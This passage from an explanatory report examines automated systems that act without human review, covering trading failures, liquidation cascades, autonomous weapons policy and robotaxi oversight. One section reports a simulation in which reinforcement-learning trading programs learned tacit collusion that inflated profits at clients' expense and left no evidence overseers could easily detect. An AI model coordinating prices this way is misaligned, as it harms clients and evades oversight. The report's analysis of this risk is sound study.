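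Rule 15c3-5 already required controls of this kind. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it did not certify compliance. Knight had never considered in its own reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices based on test data, and it fixed only that particular problem.

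### Failures that spread between firms

Knight's failure began in one firm, and that firm's limits could have contained it. Other failures arise when many firms' systems react to one another, even if each works as intended.

The best-known example is the crash of 6 May 2010. Major US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell and rebounded in a similar way, some by as much as 15%. These figures come from the executive summary of *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), as reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

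According to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the flash crash started at 2:32 p.m., when a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program therefore sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the reason.

Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report as finding that, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trades made up 49% of the total, so the whole market was trading about 236,000 contracts a minute. At that pace, a program set to 9% of volume would sell about 21,000 contracts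 a minute. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the decline to the stock market.

Position limits at the high-frequency firms would have done little, because their combined holdings barely changed. A minimum price on the original sell program might have slowed the decline, but other firms could not have imposed one. A safeguard at the exchange interrupted the fall in the E-Mini. According to the IFM, a US financial education body, an automatic mechanism at the exchange operator CME paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, exactly when the contract reached its low for the day. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Individual shares had no such safeguard at the time.

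In the crypto crash of October 2025, a protective mechanism helped to spread the losses. The mechanism applies to perpetual futures, which let traders bet on a cryptocurrency's price with no expiry date, often with borrowed money. A trader with $1,000 of collateral might hold a $10,000 bet on a rising price, so a 10% fall would wipe out the collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges stay solvent by liquidating such positions, or closing them by force. Closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which can lower the price further and push other traders below their own liquidation thresholds.

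This feedback is stronger when each forced sale causes more selling. If every dollar of liquidations leads to n more dollars on average, and n is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − n) times the initial amount. At n = 0.5 the total is double the initial amount, and at n = 0.9 it is ten times that amount. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), a study of seven such events, describes the process as subcritical, meaning that n is below 1. A subcritical cascade eventually dies out by itself, but it can still be very large.

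On 10 October 2025, a US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the crash. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That figure measures the size of the positions rather than the money lost. Some of the price fall would have happened without any feedback, and researchers cannot separate that part precisely from the part feedback caused. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, so public data show only their consequences.

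Liquidations were not enough to protect every exchange. When an exchange cannot close a losing position at a price that covers the loss, it can resort to closing the positions of traders on the winning side too, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that this happened at several large exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid. At Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed about $2.05 billion of positions that day, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies a concentrated episode between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

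These systems acted at level 4, under rules people had written in advance. A trader could have stayed well within every limit and still had a profitable position closed because other traders' collateral had run out. If that position was a hedge, closing it would have left the trader exposed on another market.

### Learning algorithms and coordinated prices

Learning algorithms could also harm a market without any firm losing money. If market makers all quote wide spreads, each earns more on every trade at its clients' expense. Competition normally prevents this, because a firm that narrows its spread wins business from the others. But algorithms that learn by trial and error may learn that undercutting is unprofitable in the long run.

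Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this idea in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They studied speculators with private information about an asset, rather than market makers. Such speculators earn more as a group if each trades cautiously, because heavy trading reveals what they know and moves the price. They replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs that did not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. The programs still learned to sustain higher profits than competition would allow.

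The programs coordinated in two ways. In some conditions, they learned to trade with restraint and to respond with a spell of aggressive trading when a price move suggested cheating. In others, they shared a learning bias: after aggressive trading did badly a few times by chance, each program rarely tried it again. The second mechanism requires no strategic sophistication, so relatively simple programs might also coordinate.

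The FMSB replies that the risk is in principle the same as that of collusion between two human traders, or between two firms with highly automated strategies. It accepts that AI systems could converge on prices that benefit them all, but only if they had enough autonomy and goals that rewarded such behaviour, and it says wholesale markets have no such systems today. The simulations do not contradict this, since they show what learning programs can do in a simplified market, not what firms' systems are doing.

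The FMSB is right that clients pay the same inflated price whether people or programs coordinate it. But coordination between programs is harder to detect. Investigators of human collusion can look for messages, meetings or an agreement, and the simulated programs left none of these. The limits described above would not detect it either, because each order would have an acceptable price and size, and a loss limit is not triggered when a firm is making money. Even with the separate controls for forbidden trading patterns that the FMSB recommends, coordination would be hard to recognise from one firm's records, because the evidence is in how several firms' prices move together. An exchange or a regulator is better placed to find it because it can see all the firms' orders.

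## Why short deadlines and high volume remove the human

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders because people are too slow and there are too many orders. Card payments, heart implants, power grids and missile defence have one or both of these problems. A simple cost comparison shows when a reviewer is no longer worth having, and why a system can reach that point and still be unsafe to leave unattended.

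### When a review costs more than it saves

Suppose a person could check every decision before it takes effect. Dropping that review saves money when

p × c × L < W + D

Here p is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch in time, and L is the average loss from an error that goes through. Their product is the average loss that a review prevents. W is the reviewer's pay for one review, and D is the average cost of the delay. If reviewers reject some correct decisions, the cost of those rejections belongs on the right-hand side too.

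The numbers in the following two examples are illustrative. In both, a reviewer costs $72 an hour, or 2 cents a second.

In the first example, a market maker's software quotes a price for $10,000 of shares. One quote in 10,000 is wrong and loses $500. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each quote would catch 80% of the wrong ones. During those 10 seconds, there is a 5% chance that the market moves and a rival trades against the old price, which costs the market maker $20. The delay therefore costs an average of $1 per quote.

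In the second, a bank's software approves a $200,000 loan to a small business. It is wrong in 5% of cases, and a bad loan loses $80,000. A loan officer who spends three hours on the file would catch 40% of the bad loans. There is a 1% chance that the borrower goes elsewhere in the meantime, which would cost the bank $6,000 in profit, or an average of $60 per loan.

| | Price quote | Business loan |
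|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 0.01% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught, c | 80% | 40% |
| Loss per error, L | $500 | $80,000 |
| **Loss prevented per review, p × c × L** | **$0.04** | **$1,600** |
| Reviewer's pay, W | $0.20 | $216 |
| Cost of delay, D | $1.00 | $60 |
| **Cost per review, W + D** | **$1.20** | **$276** |

Reviewing the quote costs 30 times what it saves. Even if the delay cost nothing, the review would cost five times what it saves, so speed isn't the only reason to drop it. Reviewing the loan saves almost six times what it costs. That review would only break even if the software's error rate fell to 276/(0.4 × 80,000), or about 0.9%, or if the loss on a bad loan fell to $13,800. A lender might therefore sensibly let software decide on small loans and have a person review large ones.

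A short deadline works through c. If a review takes 10 seconds and the decision is due in a tenth of a second, the reviewer catches nothing, c is zero, and any spending on review is wasted. However, the inequality only compares a system that has a reviewer with the same system without one. It cannot show whether the unreviewed system should run at all, which requires a second condition:

B > p × L

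B is the average gain from each decision before subtracting the cost of errors. Suppose a system gains $1 per decision and makes one error in a million, but each error costs $5 million. Errors then cost $5 per decision on average, so the system loses $4 per decision and its owner should switch it off, however little time there is for review.

Both conditions are easy to misapply. Software tends to repeat a mistake until something stops it, as Knight Capital's router did, so L must include every repetition before the stop. L must also include losses to other people, even if the operator never pays for them.

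### How volume uses up reviewers

The number of people reviewing at any moment equals the decisions per second multiplied by the seconds each review takes. At 1,000 decisions a second and 10 seconds per review, that is 10,000 people. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 would take a staff of 42,000, and paying them $72 an hour would cost about $6.3 billion a year.

Each review still costs 20 cents, so volume alone does not change the comparison for a single decision. Volume matters because staff are limited, and having too few reviewers causes delays. With 9,000 reviewers instead of 10,000, the team would clear 900 decisions a second and fall behind by 100 every second. After an hour, 360,000 decisions would be waiting, and the newest would wait almost seven minutes for review. The queue would keep growing until the firm hired more people or let some decisions through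 without review.

Visa processed roughly 234 billion card transactions in its 2024 financial year, an average of about 7,400 a second. If people spent ten seconds reviewing each one, about 74,000 of them would have to be working at any moment.

Firms can instead have people review only some decisions. If software makes 1,000 decisions a second and sends the most doubtful 1% to people, 100 reviewers are enough. Those decisions run at level 2 on the oversight scale and the other 99% at level 4. This arrangement depends on the software correctly identifying its doubtful decisions, because reviewers never see errors it makes with high confidence.

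### Five systems outside trading

The figures below are approximate, and the false-action rates are not comparable with one another because each has a different denominator.

| System | Deadline | What triggers action | False actions | Who sets the rules | Oversight scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud authorisation | A second or two | A fraud score above a threshold | Perhaps four in five flagged payments are genuine | The bank that issued the card | Level 4 for most payments |
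| Online advertising auction | About 0.1 seconds | Someone opens a page with advertising space | No agreed measure | The advertiser sets goals and a budget; the exchange sets the auction rules | Level 4 for each bid |
| Implantable defibrillator | Seconds to about a minute | A heart rate above a set limit for a set time | 4–20% of patients in 1.4 years, depending on settings | The cardiologist, within the manufacturer's options | Level 4 |
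| Protective relay | About 0.1 seconds | Current or voltage outside set limits | About 5–10% of operations are faulty | The grid company's engineers, under industry standards | Level 4 |
| Patriot missile defence | About a minute in one 2003 case | A radar track that fits the profile of a threat | 2 of 11 targets in Iraq in 2003 | The designers and military commanders | Level 2 if the crew must approve; level 3 in automatic mode |

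When a customer taps a card, the shop's bank sends the request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. Software there scores the payment on features such as its amount, its location and the customer's habits. In 2018, MIT researchers cited an industry estimate that only about one in five flagged payments was fraudulent. Blocking flagged payments can still make sense at that rate. If a $100 payment has a 20% chance of being fraud, letting it through costs $20 on average. If blocking a genuine payment costs the bank $5 in lost fees and goodwill, blocking costs $4 on average. A wrong block is also easy to undo, because the bank can text the customer, who confirms the payment and tries again.

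Advertising auctions take place while a web page loads. An exchange describes the page and the visitor to many bidding programs, and each program estimates how likely the visitor is to buy something. If a sale is worth $50 to the advertiser and the estimated chance is 1 in 5,000, the program can bid up to 1 cent. No single bid can do the advertiser much harm, and the budget caps the total. However, a program can count clicks and purchases but cannot easily determine whether the advertisement caused a purchase, so it can score well on those counts and still waste money. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, found that 15% of the spending it examined went to websites that exist mainly to carry advertisements.

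An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. Nobody could approve each shock, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% with every minute without one. Still, the device can wait longer than designers had assumed, and waiting avoids treating the many fast rhythms that end by themselves. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups with different settings. Conventional settings started treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute and after 1 second at higher rates. A second group's devices waited 60 seconds at 170–199 beats and 12 seconds at 200–249. Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20% of patients with conventional settings received unnecessary treatment, compared with 5% of those whose devices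 waited longer. In the third group, whose devices did not treat rates below 200, 4% received unnecessary treatment, and significantly fewer patients died than in the conventional group.

Protective relays disconnect a power line when they detect a short circuit, which could destroy equipment or injure people. The relay measures current and voltage, compares them with its settings and signals a circuit breaker to open, all within a few cycles of the alternating current. If lightning caused the fault, the breaker can often reconnect the line automatically moments later. Over roughly the past decade, about 5% to 10% of relay operations in North America have been faulty, counting both failures to act and unnecessary disconnections. But a relay checks its line continuously and rarely acts, so a far smaller share of its decisions are wrong.

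A relay can also cause great harm while working as its engineers set it. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected the Sammis–Star transmission line, which had no short circuit. Heavy load and low voltage had produced readings that looked like a distant fault. The power moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and within about eight minutes the blackout had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting around 50 million people. Each relay protected its own line, and none had information about the whole grid. Regulators later introduced a standard that requires relay settings to tolerate heavy loads.

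### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Its software classifies each track by features such as speed, altitude and flight path, and checks for an electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery could not communicate fully with other units. The Patriot crew had about a minute to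 decide whether to fire.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to published accounts, the crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. Between these two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, without injuring anyone.

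A person decided to fire on the Tornado, so the battery was at level 2 for that shot. The crew relied on the incorrect classification and had no independent information to challenge it, so in the model c was close to zero even though someone approved the launch. The error also created their deadline, because an incoming missile leaves a crew about a minute, whereas a Tornado returning home would have imposed no time limit.

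The Patriot's error rate depends on what one counts. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting the two allied aircraft they also shot down, nearly one in five of their 11 targets was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one flight in 20,000. The second rate is much lower, but it includes many flights that never came near a battery that might have fired. The review concluded that the system had been too automatic and recommended more operator control.

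### Conditions that make a missing reviewer tolerable

Four conditions recur in these systems: a short deadline, a narrow task, a measurable result and a limit on the possible loss. The business loan is a contrasting case.

| System | Short deadline | Narrow task | Measurable result | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud authorisation | Yes | Yes | Mostly; customers report fraud and wrong blocks | Yes, by the amount of the payment |
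| Advertising auction | Yes | Yes | Partly; the effect on sales is uncertain | Yes for the advertiser, by the budget |
| Implantable defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Yes; the device records the heart rhythm | One patient, though an error can be fatal |
| Protective relay | Yes | Yes | Yes; engineers can examine the fault records | Usually one line, but not in a cascade |
| Patriot | Yes, if the target really is a missile | Less so when friendly aircraft are nearby | Often only after the shot | No |
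| Business loan | No | Yes | Only after months or years | Yes, by the size of the loan |

Every system that acts alone has a short deadline, including the one that killed allied aircrew, so a short deadline is not enough to make acting alone safe. It explains why nobody reviews a decision, but people can accept the result because of the other three conditions. Because the task is narrow, engineers can test the system on most of the situations it will meet. Measurable results let people find errors and change the settings, as cardiologists did after MADIT-RIT and grid engineers did after the blackout. Because the possible loss is bounded, people can tolerate the errors that remain.

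The defibrillator is the exception, because an unnecessary shock can itself set off a dangerous rhythm. Its use is still justified because B is so large: without the device, a patient whose heart stops pumping outside hospital will probably die, and doctors implant it only in people with a raised risk. Missile defence has a similar justification while missiles are arriving. That justification weakens when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the air, because firing on most of the tracks would then bring no benefit and could kill someone.

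### US rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on when a weapon may act without approval, in 2012. The version in force, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. That includes weapons an operator can stop, so the category covers both level 3 and level 4. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

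The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. A missile that guides itself to a tank the operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area for any tank of that model is autonomous.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request operator input. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets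 or environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

One exemption from this senior review covers weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which correspond to the short deadlines and high volume described above. The weapon may be used only against materiel (equipment rather than people), and an operator must supervise it and be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. These weapons run at level 3. A Patriot defending a base in automatic mode seems to qualify. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and in 2003 two Patriots misidentified crewed aircraft as missiles and hit them.

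The directive also allows the trade-off in the model. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and states this does not mean "never engaging targets". It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

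The paper argues that officials still apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the strike decision may actually be made by the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes that the directive cover any such software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories and warns that people routinely confuse them. The two proposals are similar because the directive's test already concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of. The confusion extends beyond Washington, as international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

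According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is routine. The CSIS paper finds that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Yet the paper's recommendations describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

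The main pressure towards autonomy on these drones is jamming, which can cut the continuous radio link to an operator that most of them need. If a drone has to wait for approval after losing the link, the mission fails, so D in the model becomes very large. That is a strong military argument for letting the drone continue alone. But jamming doesn't change p, which depends on whether the drone can tell a soldier from a civilian, or L, which depends on how many people it could kill by mistake.

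In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using anti-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns equipment approval and does not change the rules for using the equipment. Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin initial operations.

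There is little evidence on how carefully the Pentagon develops such systems, and what exists is not very reassuring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, without monitoring a weapon, engineers would lack the kind of measurable results that allowed them to correct relays and defibrillators.

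The dispute has also reached the companies that supply AI models. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That policy would leave limits on autonomy to the law and the department's own directive, which was about to be rewritten, rather than to supplier contracts. Early in 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

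No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The US directive also treats weapons aimed at people more strictly than those aimed at equipment, but it requires senior review instead of a ban.

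Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party could block a binding agreement in 2028 as well.

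## Driverless vehicles, trains and mining trucks

Some driverless vehicles also operate at level 4, like the trading and fast protective systems above. Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than 20 cities, mining companies have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, and the first driverless metro lines opened in the 1980s. These vehicles all work for hours at a time with nobody reviewing when they brake or turn.

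### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, with no employee aboard during rides. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. California therefore probably accounts for most of Waymo's rides.

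Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu reported about 3.4 million driverless rides for the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 260,000 a week. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026. These include London and Hong Kong, where it is still testing, so it runs taxi services in fewer than 30.

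Two smaller Chinese companies also operate abroad. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, describes driverless services in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and part of Shanghai. Pony AI has also carried invited passengers in Zagreb without a safety operator since September. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis in China average 21 rides a day each. Waymo's average is about 18, calculated from its weekly rides and fleet size. WeRide also runs a bus at Zurich Airport with no safety operator aboard.

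Tesla's status is less clear. It launched in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. But in August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running by itself, which suggests that Tesla removed the operators gradually. By early November, Tesla offered rides without a safety operator in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). It has since launched in San Antonio, without specifying whether operators would be aboard. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still sit behind the wheel because Tesla lacks the permits for driverless passenger service in California.

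The size of Tesla's fleet is a poor guide to how much it drives. In November, Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Tesla cars and 1,321 Waymo cars, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so they cover the distance Tesla's robotaxis had driven in about four days.

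Some robotaxis have no driving controls for passengers to use. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opened to riders in Austin in September and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle also has no steering wheel, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later, initially offering free rides.

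| Operator | Fleet | Safety person aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Not on public rides |
| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 (2025) | Not on its driverless services; testing continues elsewhere |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (September 2026) | Not on its driverless services in China, nor on invited rides in Zagreb |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 robotaxis (October 2026) | Not on its driverless services, such as the one in Abu Dhabi; varies elsewhere |
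| Tesla | 1,507 registered in Texas (November 2026) | Not in seven cities; yes in the Bay Area; unclear in San Antonio |
| Zoox | Dozens (2025) | Not on public rides |

### Lorries, mines and railways

Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. The US company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar. The software still did all the driving, so the lorry remained at SAE level 4, but the observer lowered it to level 3 on the oversight scale. Pony AI earned $18 million from its lorries in the third quarter, slightly more than from its robotaxis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). That revenue may have come from lorries with people in the cab, since Pony AI describes only early deployments of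 its fully driverless light lorries.

Driverless lorries have been delayed partly because a loaded lorry needs more room to stop than a car. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres a second, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in 60 metres. A lorry that manages only 4.5 needs about 93 metres, so its sensors must detect obstacles from further away. Some rules were also written for lorries with drivers. US regulations require the driver of a stopped lorry to place warning triangles on the road, which is impossible with nobody aboard. In October 2025 the regulator allowed Aurora to use warning lights on the cab instead.

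Mines avoid many of these problems because they control who enters. In a typical open-pit system, a central computer assigns each truck a route, and the truck locates itself by satellite and stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. The mine keeps pedestrians out of the area and fits other vehicles with transponders that show their position. Controllers watch the site from an office that may be more than a thousand kilometres away. Caterpillar and Komatsu, the largest Western suppliers, each have hundreds of these trucks at work. In May 2025 the Chinese energy company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks into service at a single coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

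Railways have their own scale, with grades of automation from 0 to 4. A grade 4 train needs no staff aboard. Kobe in Japan opened such a line in 1981, Paris converted its oldest metro line in 2012, and Riyadh opened a driverless network of about 176 kilometres in December 2024. The signalling system sends each train the point up to which the track is clear. The train's computer keeps its speed below √(2ad), where a is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to that point, so that the train can stop before reaching it. With 200 metres of clear track and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. Many of these lines also have platform doors that keep people off the track.

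Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains on about 1,700 kilometres of track in Western Australia since 2018. In May 2024, one of them hit stationary wagons and derailed, but nobody was injured. The software depends on accurate information about what is on the line, even on a private railway.

Mine and metro operators limit what their driverless vehicles must handle by changing the surroundings. A robotaxi operator cannot clear pedestrians from a city, so it has to restrict where and when its cars drive.

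### How a car keeps to its operating domain

Before most robotaxi services open, employees drive the streets to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and speed limits. During a ride, the car works out its position by comparing what its sensors detect with this map. The sensors also detect things that aren't on the map, such as roadworks or a parked van. The route planner uses only roads that the operator has approved, so passengers can't book a ride to a destination outside the approved area.

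Tesla relies less on detailed maps. Its system is a neural network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times, yet its robotaxis also keep to fixed zones. UA.News describes these as parts of cities where the cars mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways. Tesla hopes to let private owners use its software without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the same zones. The boundaries therefore depend on where the company is willing to let its cars drive alone, as well as on any need for maps.

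Weather can suddenly shrink the domain. UA.News reports that Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for five months after cars became stuck on flooded roads. The map was still accurate, but the cars drove into streets that the water had made impassable. To stay within a domain, the software must recognise when conditions have moved outside it, which can be harder than checking a position against a boundary. Snow is likely to be a similar test in Denver, where Waymo opened on 1 September.

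### The safe stop

While the car drives, software also compares the sensors' readings with one another and checks the brakes, steering, power supply and computers for faults. Waymo's cars have backup braking and steering, and a backup computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

A driverless car's response to a fault depends on how serious the fault is. After a minor one, such as a dirty sensor, the car might finish its trip and return to the depot. After a more serious one, it pulls over at the next suitable place. If it cannot safely get that far, it brakes in its lane with its hazard lights on. Pulling over or stopping in the lane can serve as the fallback that SAE level 4 requires.

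Stopping can cause harm. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

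Stopping in the lane carries a different risk because the car can block other road users. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in early March 2026. A train that halts on its own track rarely creates this problem. A robotaxi needs some way to get moving again, often with help from a person.

### Remote assistance

Suppose a robotaxi comes to a street where cones close the lane and a worker is waving at traffic. The usual procedure has five steps:

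1. The car slows or stops and sends a request to a remote centre, with live images from its cameras.
2. An agent there looks at the images and the car's own model of its surroundings.
3. The agent answers a specific question, such as whether the road is closed, or marks a path that the car could take.
4. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect. It can reject a suggested path if, for example, a pedestrian is standing in it.
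5. The car drives on by itself. If it still can't proceed, the operator sends an employee to drive it away.

Remote assistance differs from remote driving in that the agent normally has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a connection delay makes the car wait rather than swerve. Waymo replies to critics that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning, and that an independent audit found the system autonomous by industry standards.

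On the oversight scale, the car is at level 4 for nearly every manoeuvre, because no agent watches it unless it asks for help. It is not at level 3, because an agent who is busy with another car cannot step in. When the car will not move until an agent confirms a decision, that decision is at level 2, and the car then returns to level 4. This arrangement has the same weakness as the bank that sends its most doubtful payments to a person, because the system has to recognise a problem before a person can help. An agent could have helped the San Antonio cars avoid the floodwater they drove into only if the cars had first recognised the danger.

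In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. A safety driver in each car would have required 3,000 people at once. The ratio works only if requests are rare. Assuming an agent spends 30 seconds on each request, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, which allows each car one request about every 21 minutes. With any realistic response time, the agents would fall behind if many cars asked for help at once.

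### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, around a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across whole districts. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

However, the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. This rarely caused problems, because few lights usually fail at the same time. During the blackout the requests arrived together, and agents could not answer them fast enough. Cars waited at junctions, adding to traffic jams already forming. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

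A queue can form quickly with the 70 agents in the example above. If 400 cars each send a request every two minutes, 200 requests arrive every minute and the agents clear 140. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait more than four minutes. Hiring more agents would help, but the company would have to pay most of them to sit idle between blackouts.

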